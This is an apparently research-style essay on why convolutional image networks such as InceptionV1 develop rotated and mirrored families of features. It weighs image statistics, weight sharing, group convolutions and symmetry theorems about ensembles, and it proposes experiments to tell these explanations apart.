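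In the deeper layers, Fisher information about orientation peaked about 5 degrees to either side of the common orientations and dipped exactly at them, because many narrowly tuned units responded most strongly at those orientations. This does not fit the simplest theory of efficient coding, in which a network preserves as much information about its input as possible. That theory predicts Fisher information proportional to the square of an orientation's frequency, so an orientation twice as common should have four times the information. Henderson and Serences suggest that the network may need to detect common orientations more than to measure them precisely. A family of detectors would suit that need better than a smooth code for reporting exact angles, although both can produce such peaks in information.

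The bias appeared early in training, with clear peaks up to 15 degrees from vertical and horizontal after 50,000 of 400,000 steps. The measured bias was generally largest at 100,000 steps and then declined.

Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues offer a possible explanation in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (2022). They found that networks trained to recognize objects are more sensitive to common features, and showed mathematically that gradient descent, the usual training method, favours common features even without a limit on the network's resources. In a simple linear model, a weight that learns to reproduce a feature with variance σ² approaches its final value as

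w(t) = 1 − exp(−ησ²t)

where η is the learning rate. If vertical edges have twice the variance of diagonal ones, the vertical weight reaches 86% of its final value by the time the diagonal weight reaches 63%. Later, both approach 100% and the difference disappears. Real networks are not linear, but the model matches the decline that Henderson and Serences observed. It also suggests that a rare orientation gets its detector later, not that it never gets one.

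### Training data of other kinds

Data other than photographs may also produce such kernels. In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected more than 1.4 billion 3 × 3 kernels from hundreds of networks trained on many tasks and kinds of image. They compared the distributions of kernel shapes and concluded that almost any dataset can be used for pretraining if it is large and varied enough. This suggests that small kernels do not depend closely on what the images show. But a distribution of shapes does not show whether one layer contains the same pattern at several orientations, so the comparison neither confirms nor refutes the idea that image statistics explain the families.

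The account makes clearer predictions for data with different symmetries. Satellite and microscope images often have no natural top, so networks trained on them should have rotated copies of features even in later layers and for large patterns. Networks trained on spectrograms, which plot the frequencies in a sound against time, should have more specialized units and fewer complete rotated families, even in early layers. This is because rotating a spectrogram by 90 degrees turns a steady tone into a click, which may be more or less common and have a different meaning.

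A direct test of whether image statistics explain why the families exist would be to remove some orientations from the training photographs. Similar experiments on animals, reviewed by Henderson and Serences, show that raising kittens or mice among contours of a single orientation can change how many cells in their visual cortex prefer each orientation. But animals raised with only diagonal lines still had some cells tuned to vertical and horizontal, so experience does not fully explain orientation preferences in the brain.

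Researchers could remove all contours within, say, 20 degrees of one diagonal from the training images, then train a network from random weights. If the data alone determine the members of a family, the network should develop the rest of the family but no detectors for that diagonal. Units that still responded to the diagonal would need further checks, because they could be broadly tuned detectors for nearby orientations.

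## Does convolutional weight sharing explain the families?

Weight sharing alone does not explain the rotated and mirrored copies in InceptionV1. It makes each kernel use the same weights at every position, but it does not constrain how the kernels of different units relate to each other. A layer of ten unrelated kernels is as translation equivariant as a layer of ten rotated copies of one kernel.

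Weight sharing alone also can't explain why rotated copies are common in the early layers of InceptionV1 and less prominent in the middle ones, since all the network's convolutional layers share weights over positions. Weight sharing could still contribute indirectly, by changing what the units have to learn.

### Freed units and pooled orientations

Convolution generally removes the need to learn translated copies of each feature, as Olah and colleagues point out. Suppose a layer without weight sharing has 64 units, each of which detects its pattern in one place. Detecting vertical edges across an 8 × 8 grid of positions would take all 64. In a convolutional layer, one unit covers every position, leaving 63 for other patterns. Those units could detect rotated edges, but they could also detect spots, textures or colours. Weight sharing therefore leaves room for a rotated family but doesn't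 make one more likely than 63 unrelated detectors.

Weight sharing also makes families easier to notice. The 64 units of conv2d0 each act at 12,544 positions, so a layer without sharing would need 802,816 separate detectors to do the same work. Researchers looking for rotated copies in such a layer would first have to sort through thousands of translated ones. Olah and colleagues count this simplification among their biggest advantages over neuroscientists. Part of the apparent link between convolution and rotated families may therefore exist because the families are easier to find in convolutional networks.

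A stronger argument combines weight sharing with the content of the photographs. Suppose every training image shows a bright coin in the centre of a dark table. At the coin's left edge, the bright side is on the right, so a unit fixed at that position needs only the Sobel kernel K1. A unit at the bottom edge needs K2, one at the right edge K3 and one at the top K4. A layer without weight sharing therefore needs only one kernel at each of these positions. A convolutional layer needs the same four rotated kernels but applies all of them everywhere, so only the convolutional layer has the whole family at a single position.

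Real photographs vary much more, so edges in most directions appear at most positions. The size of the effect depends on how much the common orientations differ across the frame, which one could measure in ImageNet. Even in the coin example, the orientations come from the images. If every photograph contained only vertical stripes, weight sharing would not lead the layer to develop a horizontal detector.

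### Fully connected networks

In a fully connected layer, each unit has a separate weight for every pixel. Olah and colleagues state that a network with such layers, trained on a visual task, learns Gabor filters at different positions, orientations and scales. That would show that weight sharing is unnecessary for such families, but they cite no experiment to support the claim.

*Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) reviews earlier work on standard image classification. In this task, by contrast, fully connected networks don't develop localized, repeated filters without special measures such as weight pruning or complex penalties. Fully connected networks also classify images less accurately than convolutional ones.

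Ingrosso and Goldt then showed that a fully connected network can learn translated copies from suitable data. They generated artificial images by drawing a smooth random field z and sharpening it:

x = erf(gz/√2) / Z(g)

The function erf is S-shaped and levels off at −1 and 1. A larger g gives sharper edges, and Z(g) keeps the variance of each pixel at 1. The images belonged to two classes, one with finer blotches than the other. A network with 100 hidden units learned to distinguish the classes with more than 98% accuracy.

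To measure whether a unit's weights were concentrated in one place, they used the inverse participation ratio:

IPR(w) = Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)²

The measure of how concentrated a unit's weights are equals 1 if only one weight is non-zero and 1/D if all D weights have the same size. About half of the units developed large weights in one small region, while the others learned wave patterns that extended across the image. With one-dimensional inputs, the localized units together covered the whole input, and their weights closely resembled the kernels of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

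The researchers also trained the network on normally distributed noise with the same covariance as the images. No localized units formed, so the copies depended on sharp edges and other structure that covariance does not capture. Edges in photographs also matter to sparse coding because covariance does not capture them.

This experiment shows that symmetry in the data can produce copies that the architecture does not require. It shows this only for translation, because Ingrosso and Goldt did not test orientation. Their random fields have no preferred direction, since the correlation between two points depends only on the distance between them. But a detector for round spots would need no rotated copies, because rotation leaves it unchanged. Ingrosso and Goldt propose studying other symmetry groups in the same way, including how much data a network needs to learn each one.

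The main practical benefit of weight sharing may be that it gives each kernel more training data. The one-dimensional experiment used 10 million examples for inputs of only 100 pixels. In InceptionV1, each first-layer kernel receives 12,544 patches from every image, or about 16 billion patches from one pass through 1.3 million photographs. A kernel fixed at one position would receive 1.3 million. If a fully connected network trained on photographs lacks rotated families, that may simply be because it has not learned the localized detectors that make them up.

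### Sparse coding and the visual cortex

Sparse coding is better evidence because it learned Gabor-like patterns from real photographs even though nothing in the method ties any two patterns together. Other models trained on natural images without labels give similar results. In *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models* (2018), the first layer of a four-layer model learned Gabor filters, and the second layer tended to group them by stripe spacing, orientation and position. The grouping by position suggests that each filter had its own location in the image, unlike a convolutional filter, which is applied across the whole image. *Modeling correlations in spontaneous activity of visual cortex* (2013) reports strong orientation preferences in a deep Boltzmann machine, a network that learns to generate data like its training examples. Only the first-layer filters had these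 preferences, so these results don't show whether curve or high-low frequency families would form without weight sharing.

The sparse coding result is still compatible with the argument from the coin example. Olshausen and Field trained on small patches cut from many places in their photographs, so edges at all positions could shape every pattern. Sampling patches this way pools orientations much as a shared kernel does. Their result shows that copies can form without tied weights, but not that they would form in detectors that always receive the same part of the frame.

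The visual cortex also has no weight sharing, since each cell has its own connections. In the primary visual cortex, each cell responds to a small part of the visual field, and the cells for each part together cover all orientations. *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics* (2013) discusses models in which a Hebbian rule adapts a set of detectors to natural images. Such a rule changes each connection according to the activity of the cells it joins, so it cannot copy weights from a cell in one place to a cell in another.

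Eye movements expose each cell to many parts of a scene, so the cortex also pools orientations to some extent. Visual experience does not fully explain orientation preferences in animals, so the cortex shows that such families can exist without weight sharing, but not that learning from images would be enough to create them.

There is much less evidence from later visual areas. *Assessing equivariance in visual neural representations* (Jagadeesh, Xiao and Livingstone, 2024) reports recordings from 29 neurons in one monkey's inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects, as the monkey viewed 20 computer-generated objects from 50 viewpoints each. The researchers searched for three combinations of the neurons' responses that would rotate as the viewpoint did. The best combinations predicted one view from another better than chance, but only about as well as a late layer of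 AlexNet and less well than the raw pixels. Weight sharing made no obvious difference in this comparison, but turning an object in three dimensions reveals new surfaces, so the test is weak evidence about rotating a flat image.

### Curve features in vision transformers

Vision transformers process images very differently from InceptionV1, but they also contain curve features at many angles. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* measured these features by drawing curves with different angles and curvatures inside the image patches. For each angle, it recorded a feature's highest activation across all patches and images.

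They also estimated which earlier features contribute to the curve features. In one example, colour contrasts combine into a line feature, lines combine into a curve feature, and lines and curves combine into a feature for the upper half of a curved shape. This resembles the sequence in InceptionV1. They found similar circuits in DINOv2 and CLIP, two models that learned without a fixed list of object categories, so these circuits don't require ImageNet classification either.

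However, transformers don't isolate the effect of weight sharing, because they also share weights across patches. The first step uses the same weights to turn every patch into a list of numbers, which is equivalent to a convolution whose kernel moves one whole patch at a time. The later layers also apply the same weights to every patch. Transformers differ from convolutional networks mainly in adding information about each patch's position and using attention to combine information across patches.

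The sharing is coarser than in InceptionV1. With patches 16 pixels wide, a shift of 16 pixels moves the contents of each patch into the next one, where the same weights apply, but a shift of five pixels changes what every patch contains. Each pixel in a patch has its own weights, so the network needs separate detectors for the same pattern at different positions within the patch. One early feature, for example, detects an L-shaped corner only when it is aligned with the patch grid, not when it is split across several patches.

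Researchers could use this as a partial test by checking whether curve features for a single position within a patch still cover all angles. The published tuning test cannot show whether they do, because it takes the maximum over patches and images, which hides where a curve must lie to activate a feature. The features it tested are also combinations of sparse autoencoder units, and sparse autoencoders may split one continuous code for orientation into many pieces.

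Comparing the equivariance scores of transformers and convolutional networks also does not show whether weight sharing explains the families, because the two architectures differ in much more than how finely they share weights.

### Sharing weights over rotations

Designers can build in rotated copies by extending weight sharing from positions to rotations. In the group convolution that Cohen and Welling introduced, the first layer computes

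[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y)

where f is the image, ψ is the kernel, and the sum runs over pixels y. The result has a value for every g, which is a position together with a rotation. A later layer therefore receives activations that depend on both, and computes

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h)

where h runs over all positions and rotations in the previous layer. (Both equations leave out the sum over different kinds of feature.)

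The weight from h to g depends only on g⁻¹h, which describes h as seen from g. If a transformation u acts on both, the weight stays the same, because

(ug)⁻¹(uh) = g⁻¹u⁻¹uh = g⁻¹h

This is the weight symmetry W[a → b] = W[T(a) → T(b)] as an exact rule. If the group contains only shifts, g⁻¹h is the difference between two positions, and the rule reduces to ordinary convolution.

Sharing weights over quarter turns reduces the number of weights between two such layers by a factor of four, so designers can use more detectors. If they halve the number of patterns and give each one four orientations, the layer has twice as many feature maps with about the same number of weights.

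*Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) discusses a theorem by Kondor and Trivedi, which states that a network is equivariant to a group if and only if it has a convolutional structure. The structure has to match the group, so equivariance to rotation requires weights that repeat over rotations. Sharing weights over positions does not supply that repetition, so the theorem does not show that ordinary convolution causes rotated families. The theorem applies to the finished network, whether a designer imposed the repetition or training produced it.

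Cohen and Welling tested group convolutions on CIFAR10, using networks with roughly equal numbers of weights. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network misclassified:

| Network | Weights shared over | Original training images | With flipped and shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN | Positions | 9.44% | 8.86% |
| All-CNN | Positions and quarter turns | 8.84% | 7.67% |
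| All-CNN | Positions, quarter turns and reflections | 7.59% | 7.04% |
| ResNet44 | Positions | 9.45% | 5.61% |
| ResNet44 | Positions, quarter turns and reflections | 6.46% | 4.94% |

The objects in these photographs are usually upright, so the gains suggest that rotated and mirrored detectors are useful even when whole images are not symmetric. The gains also suggest that the ordinary networks either had not learned all the useful copies or had used more weights or data to learn them.

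Another experiment tested whether a network benefits from keeping the rotated copies of each feature separate. On randomly rotated handwritten digits, an ordinary network had an error of 5.03%. A network with group convolutions had an error of 3.21% when it merged the four orientations after every layer, and 2.28% when it kept them separate until the end. This supports preferring equivariance to invariance inside a network, and the later layers of an ordinary network could benefit from separate orientations in the same way.

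### One Gabor filter for a whole dictionary

Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011), in *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, went further and built a sparse coding model with a single learned filter, u. The model creates every other pattern by scaling, rotating and shifting it:

w = translate(rotate(scale(u)))

The model used between 500 and 4,000 random transformations, covering all angles and shifts of up to 15 pixels. During training, the errors from all the transformed copies adjusted the same u, which became a Gabor-like edge detector. The model needed about half as many active patterns as ordinary sparse coding to reconstruct new CIFAR10 images equally well.

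The comparison favours the single filter partly because the training set was small. With only 5,000 images, many patterns in the larger ordinary dictionaries were copies of whole training images, while the single-filter model needed fewer than 100 images to learn its edge detector. Still, the single-filter model's success suggests that the patterns in an ordinary dictionary are mostly versions of one edge detector, repeated at different positions and orientations. If so, convolution removes the repetition across positions, but the network must still learn a separate filter for each orientation.

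Olah and colleagues point out that learned copies have also inspired designers to share weights. They cite the single-Gabor model as a response to the rotated and rescaled filters that remained in the first layers of convolutional networks. The rotated copies came before this sharing, which is the reverse of what we would expect if they were merely a by-product of it.

Theodosis and Ba (2022), in *Learning unfolded networks with a cyclic group structure*, compared learned and built-in rotations in convolutional networks, all with four layers of 60 filters. The baseline learned all 60 filters in each layer independently. The other networks learned either 15 filters per layer and rotated each by quarter turns, or 10 and rotated each in steps of 60 degrees.

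| Network | Trainable weights | Accuracy on CIFAR10 | Accuracy on rotated digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 free filters | 56,290 | 71.9% | 85.5% |
| 15 filters, 4 rotations each | 21,730 | 72.2% | 86.6% |
| 10 filters, 6 rotations each | 17,890 | 73.1% | 80.1% |

On CIFAR10, the networks with built-in rotations did slightly better than the baseline with less than half the weights. The researchers noticed that two of the baseline's first-layer filters looked like rotated versions of each other, and suggested that the baseline was using weights to learn copies that the other networks produced by rotation. But one pair of filters matched by eye can't show how many of the 60 were copies. The six-rotation network's lower accuracy on rotated digits may be due to interpolation, since 60-degree turns do not fit the pixel grid.

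### A network with forced rotations

Olah and colleagues' network with 16 built-in rotations applies the same idea to later layers. It learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary, divot and oriented fur detectors. Half of its units had to be invariant to rotation, so a detector for a curve facing one way could form only in the other half, where the architecture supplied the remaining 15 orientations. The network could have learned different patterns there, so its learning curves and boundaries again is some evidence that InceptionV1's large families contain patterns for which rotated copies are useful.

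The researchers describe the network's accuracy as "abysmal" and say that they put no effort into tuning it. Features from a network that classifies poorly are weak evidence about which features a good classifier needs. Its early features may still be meaningful, because a network may detect curves well and combine them badly in later layers. We can't attribute the poor accuracy to the forced rotations, since the smaller networks of Cohen and Welling and of Theodosis and Ba performed well with them. The lack of tuning, the invariant half of the units, and interpolation at 16 angles could each have contributed.

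The visual matching is a separate weakness. Olah and colleagues report counterparts for many of the large families, but they do not count how many families lack one or how many new patterns have no equivalent in InceptionV1. A better test would mix feature visualizations from the forced network with some from an unrelated network, then ask people who do not know which network each came from to sort them into InceptionV1's families. Another test would present drawn curves and textures to the forced network and InceptionV1 and compare their units' tuning.

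### The missing comparison

Weight sharing does not guarantee rotated families, because a convolutional layer can hold unrelated kernels. It is also unnecessary for families of Gabor-like filters, since sparse coding learns them without it. It is not known whether curve and high-low frequency detectors need it, because every trained network in which researchers have reported them shares weights in some form. Weight sharing probably helps families form, because it gives each kernel far more training data, brings together edges from different positions and leaves units free for other patterns.

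Researchers could test this by comparing ordinary convolutional networks with locally connected ones. A locally connected unit also looks at a small patch at each position, but uses separate weights at each position. Unlike a fully connected network, a locally connected network does not have to learn that nearby pixels are related, so it would differ from the convolutional network only in weight sharing. On 32 × 32 colour images, a first layer with 64 units and 7 × 7 kernels would have 9,408 weights with sharing and about 9.6 million without, which is feasible to train.

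Both networks should have several layers, so that curve detectors can form. The researchers should train each kind from several random starting points, both with and without large random shifts of the photographs, since shifts expose every position to edges from the whole image. They would then count how many orientations of the same pattern the units cover at a single position.

If the locally connected network develops full families even without shifts, the families don't require weight sharing. If it develops them only with shifts, they depend on the filters at each position learning from edges in all parts of the photographs, and tied weights are just one way to achieve that. If only the convolutional network develops them, the researchers would still need to train the locally connected one on many more images to find out whether it failed for lack of tied weights or only for lack of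 data.

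## Why does a single network hold several copies?

Photographs contain edges at every orientation, and weight sharing allows units to detect them, but neither requires a network to learn several copies of the same pattern. Another possible explanation is that gradient descent has no built-in bias toward a square kernel over the same kernel rotated by 90 degrees. This can be proved under certain conditions, but it does not imply that a trained network contains both kernels.

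### The symmetry argument

Let f(x; θ) be a classifier's output for image x, where θ stands for all its weights. Let g be a quarter turn, and let gθ be the network after rotating every kernel by g. The argument has five steps:

1. Rotating the image and every kernel together leaves the answer unchanged: f(gx; gθ) = f(x; θ).
2. Suppose the rotated image gx is as common in the training data as x and has the same label. The loss L, which is the average error over the data, is then the same for both networks: L(gθ) = L(θ).
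3. The gradients are therefore rotated copies of each other: ∇L(gθ) = g∇L(θ).
4. A training step subtracts a multiple η of the gradient, so gθ − η∇L(gθ) = g(θ − η∇L(θ)). If you rotate the starting kernels, training produces the rotated version of the original result.
5. The starting weights are independent random numbers from one distribution, so a rotated start is as likely as the original. Every trained network is therefore as likely as its rotated version.

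Real training uses small random batches of images, but the conclusion still holds because any sequence of batches is as likely as the same sequence with every image rotated.

A loss with two weights shows what the conclusion allows. Suppose a mirror flip exchanges the weights u and v, and

L(u, v) = (u + v − 1)² + u²v²

The flip leaves L unchanged, and L is zero at (1, 0) and (0, 1). With small steps, gradient descent ends at (1, 0) if u starts larger and at (0, 1) if v does. Over many random starts, the two results are equally common, but u and v are unequal in each.

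### Where the argument is exact

| Part of the setup | Symmetry holds | Symmetry breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation angle | Quarter turns and flips of square kernels | Other angles, which need interpolation |
| Kernel that moves two pixels at a time | Odd image width | Even image width |
| Padding at the borders | Equal on all sides | Unequal |
| Data | Transformed images equally common, with the same labels | Upright photographs under quarter turns |
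| Starting weights | Same distribution at every kernel position | Kernels that start with an orientation |

InceptionV1 breaks the symmetry slightly in its first layer. Its kernels there are 7 pixels wide and are applied at 112 positions spaced 2 pixels apart, so they span 111 × 2 + 7 = 229 pixels. A photograph 224 pixels wide needs 5 pixels of padding, which cannot be split equally between left and right.

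The data matter more, because Step 2 requires whole images and their labels to be symmetric. Photographs are nearly symmetric under left-right flips but not under quarter turns, so the argument applies fairly well to InceptionV1's mirror pairs and only loosely to its rotated families, including the curve detectors.

### Symmetry across many networks

Even when all its conditions hold, the argument only describes what happens across many training runs. Suppose a layer has room for one edge detector, which faces one of four directions at random in each run. The symmetry is exact because all four directions are equally likely, but no network contains two copies. The argument is also consistent with a layer of ten detectors that all face the same random direction.

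The main theorems concern ensembles, which average the outputs of networks trained from different random starts. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved that when infinitely wide networks are trained on every rotated version of each example, their average over all random starts is exactly equivariant at any point in training, even for inputs unlike the training data.

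One test used fully connected networks trained to predict the energy of a 5 × 5 grid of magnetic spins, which stays the same when the grid is rotated by a quarter turn. For inputs unlike the training data, the predictions of individual networks varied across the four rotations by about 82% of a typical energy, compared with about 0.8% for large ensembles of wide networks. Another test used convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing in 16 orientations and tested on handwritten digits. On average, an individual network gave the same answer as it did for the unrotated digit in 12.8 of 16 orientations, compared with 15.2 for an ensemble of 100 networks.

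The theorem also applies to untrained networks, whose units do not yet detect anything in particular, so an ensemble's equivariance is not evidence that its members have learned families of features.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2024) extended the result to networks of any width and to training on random batches. Their proof assumes that the starting weights have a symmetric distribution and that the transformation maps the architecture's set of allowed weights onto itself.

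To test the second condition, they trained ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks on randomly rotated digits. In one ensemble, the permitted kernel positions formed a shape that a quarter turn leaves unchanged. In the others, extra corner weights broke this symmetry. The table shows how many of four orientations received the same answer as the unrotated image:

| Kernels | Digits | Grey photographs |
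|---|---|---|
| Symmetric shape | 3.97 | 3.89 |
| Asymmetric shape, corner weights start at zero | 3.96 | 3.82 |
| Asymmetric shape, all weights start at random | 3.91 | 3.66 |

The differences go in the predicted direction but are small. The ensembles that started asymmetric also seemed to become more equivariant during training, which the theorem does not predict. Nordenfors and Flinth suggest that training may pull asymmetric distributions towards symmetric ones, but leave the question open.

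### Later work on single networks

In a follow-up, *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026) call the ensemble result "not very informative for a single model". A single network starts from one random set of weights, which is almost never symmetric. They instead average the weights from several moments late in one training run. For very wide networks, they derive that this averaging increases equivariance by more than the general improvement in performance would, and they report the predicted gain in tests on five image datasets. However, the derivation assumes that training has already come close to an equivariant solution, so it can't explain how a network gets there.

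*Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) also studies individual networks, and shows that training on transformed data combined with regularization (an added constraint or penalty that limits what the network learns) can produce equivariance. The data alone may also have some effect. In *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026), convolutional networks sharpened coarse measurements of turbulent channel flow. Their equivariance error fell as the number of training examples grew, with or without added rotated examples. The effect was stronger in the middle of the channel than near the wall, probably because a wall gives the flow preferred directions.

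Even a single equivariant network need not contain rotated copies of a feature. If a quarter turn only rotates the kernels, the network stays the same only if each kernel looks the same after the turn, which rules out every edge detector. If the transformation can also reorder the units, the network can contain families of rotated kernels. The ensemble theorem allows either kind of transformation, so it gives no reason to expect copies rather than symmetric units.

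### From many runs to one network

In a very wide network, an average over units can replace the average over runs. In *Symmetries in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Maass Martínez and Fontbona (2024) proved this kind of result for networks that average the contributions of N units. If the data and the initialization are symmetric, the distribution of weights across units stays symmetric throughout training as N goes to infinity, even if no transformed examples are added to the data. In a symmetric distribution, each kernel and its rotated versions are equally common, so a single network contains the whole family.

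A layer with few units can lack some directions by chance. If ten units each take one of four directions independently and at random, at least one direction is missing in about 22% of networks. In small experiments with 5 to 5,000 units, Maass Martínez and Fontbona found that the distribution approached symmetry as the number of units grew. Their proof assumes a smooth, bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU, and an unlimited supply of new training examples. A layer with 64 ReLU units, such as the first layer of InceptionV1, is far from these conditions.

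The same work gives a reason to prefer copies to symmetric units. On symmetric data, a symmetric distribution of units can always get as close to the lowest possible loss as any other distribution. Maass Martínez and Fontbona construct an example in which this fails if every unit must itself be symmetric.

Bökman and Kahl give another argument connecting many training runs to one network. Suppose a second network starts with mirrored versions of the first network's kernels and trains on mirrored versions of the same images in the same order. It ends up as the mirror image of the first. If images and their mirror images are equally common, the second run is an ordinary training run, just as likely as the first.

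Bökman and Kahl then apply Entezari and colleagues' conjecture that most separately trained networks can be merged with little loss of accuracy once their units are in matching order. If this is true of the twins, the first network's units must approximately match their own mirror images after reordering. Each unit is then probably either symmetric or has a mirrored partner.

The conjecture rules out the layer with one randomly oriented detector, because reordering can't turn a left-facing detector into a right-facing one. More generally, if every run learns the same set of features and training has no bias toward either direction, the set must be symmetric. So part of explaining the copies is explaining why separate runs learn the same features.

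However, if this argument were the full explanation, a network would be only as similar to its mirror image as to a network from another run, and measurements show that it is more similar. In VGG11 networks trained with the flip penalty, the barrier was 0.2% between a network and its own mirror image but 3.7% between two separate networks. Without the penalty, the difference was smaller but in the same direction. Something specific to each run must therefore also coordinate the units.

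### Covering every orientation

A network may hold several copies of a feature because it needs to cover all orientations. Suppose edges in four directions are equally common, and each direction adds 1 to the loss until some unit detects it. The first detector lowers the loss from 4 to 3, and a second lowers it to 2 only if it detects a different direction. The remaining error would therefore push the second unit towards a direction that the first one misses. Real losses do not divide so neatly, so this mechanism is a conjecture for InceptionV1.

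A network with enough units can add copies without increasing its error. Suppose the correct output for a picture is 1, and a network gives 0.9 for the upright version and 0.5 after half a turn. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13. If we add a copy of the network rotated by half a turn and average the two outputs, the result is 0.7 for both versions, with a squared error of 0.09. Maass Martínez and Fontbona prove that such averaging does not increase the mean loss when the loss function is convex and the data are symmetric. Their proof shows that copies are a good solution, but not that gradient descent finds them. It also requires extra units for the copies.

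Bökman and Kahl built mirror pairs into the first two layers of VGG11 networks and left the other layers free. When they added the flip penalty partway through training, these networks reached 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with 90.2% for ordinary networks trained the same way with about the same number of weights. Without the penalty, the two kinds had nearly the same accuracy. This suggests that mirrored early features can be useful, but that the benefit depends on how the later layers learn to use them.

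A network does not always need an edge detector for every direction, since one may be enough to notice a round object. The other directions matter when the network has to distinguish a circle from a half-circle.

### The cost of redundant units

If units are scarce, using a second one to detect the same orientation is wasteful. This would fit Bruintjes and colleagues' suggestion that narrower networks need efficient representations more. However, their evidence concerns translation, which doesn't involve copies, so applying the idea to rotated families is conjecture.

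Other observations suggest that training puts little pressure on a network to avoid redundancy. Bökman and Kahl found many kernels close to zero in the second layer of an ordinary VGG11, so training had left units unused. They also trained networks with built-in mirror pairs in every layer, which had to store symmetric kernels twice, such as one that responds to plain green. These networks reached 89.9% accuracy, against 90.1% for ordinary networks, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

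Gradient descent also has no direct way to separate duplicates. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. Random starting weights make exact duplicates unlikely, but similar units separate only if the remaining error pushes them apart. The same error may therefore both discourage redundant units and lead the network to cover missing orientations.

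Researchers could test this by training versions of InceptionV1 with different numbers of units per layer. If a shortage of units causes the orientations to spread out, narrower layers should have fewer near-duplicates and more evenly spaced orientations.

### Sparse activity and later layers

Sparse coding penalises active units, which favours several orientations, but InceptionV1 was trained without such a penalty. Its units can still be sparsely active, as curve unit 379 is, but this sparsity could result from narrow tuning rather than cause it. The idea that sparsity helped create the families is conjecture. Researchers could test it by training networks with penalties of different strengths and checking whether the number of orientations per family changes.

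Separate copies are also useful because later layers use orientation. InceptionV1's circle units, for example, combine curves with different orientations at different positions. If a layer merged all curves into one unit that ignored orientation, the next layer could not easily distinguish "( )" from ") (". The weights show that later units use the separate orientations, but they don't show that this use caused the copies to form.

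A direct test would vary how much the task depends on orientation. Bruintjes and colleagues did this in their digit experiment by requiring some networks to predict the rotation as well as the digit, and rotation equivariance in the early layers hardly changed. However, even upright digits have strokes in different directions, so oriented detectors were useful in all the networks.

In *SEIS*, a network marked the objects in a photograph, so its output had to turn with the image. Training on transformed photographs raised the equivariance score from about 0.44 to 0.63 in an early layer of the decoder, the part that produces the output map, while invariance stayed relatively low. This fits the idea that tasks shape equivariance, but the score cannot detect units that exchange places.

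### How even is a family's spacing?

The spacing of a family offers a way to test whether its units influence one another's orientations. If they don't, ten detectors should be spaced like ten random points on a circle. If the need for coverage spreads them out, the spacing should be more even. For n independent random orientations, the expected largest gap (author's calculation) is

(360/n)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) degrees

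The sum comes from treating the gaps as random waiting times, scaled to add up to 360 degrees. If n lamps each fail at a constant rate of one per year, the first fails after 1/n years on average, the next after a further 1/(n − 1) years, and so on until the last.

| Family | Gap if evenly spaced | Expected largest gap if random | Expected smallest gap if random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 curve detectors | 36° | 105° | 3.6° |
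| 15 high-low frequency detectors | 24° | 80° | 1.6° |

The largest gap varies by chance, so one family gives limited evidence. By the same calculation, ten random orientations have a largest gap below 72 degrees about 8% of the time, and below 60 degrees about 1% of the time. A largest gap of 50 degrees would be strong evidence against independent orientations, but a gap of 90 degrees would fit them well.

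The comparison should use the angles between preferred orientations rather than the empty wedges in a radial tuning curve, which are narrower because each unit also responds to nearby orientations. Preferred orientations can cluster around those that are common in the photographs, so a gap well above 105 degrees could come from the data. If researchers chose the members partly because they formed a neat circle, the spacing would look more even than it is.

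Measuring the same family in several networks, each trained from different random starting weights, would help show what causes the gaps. If the gaps appear at the same orientations in every network, the photographs or the pixel grid probably cause them. If the orientations vary, the starting weights probably do.
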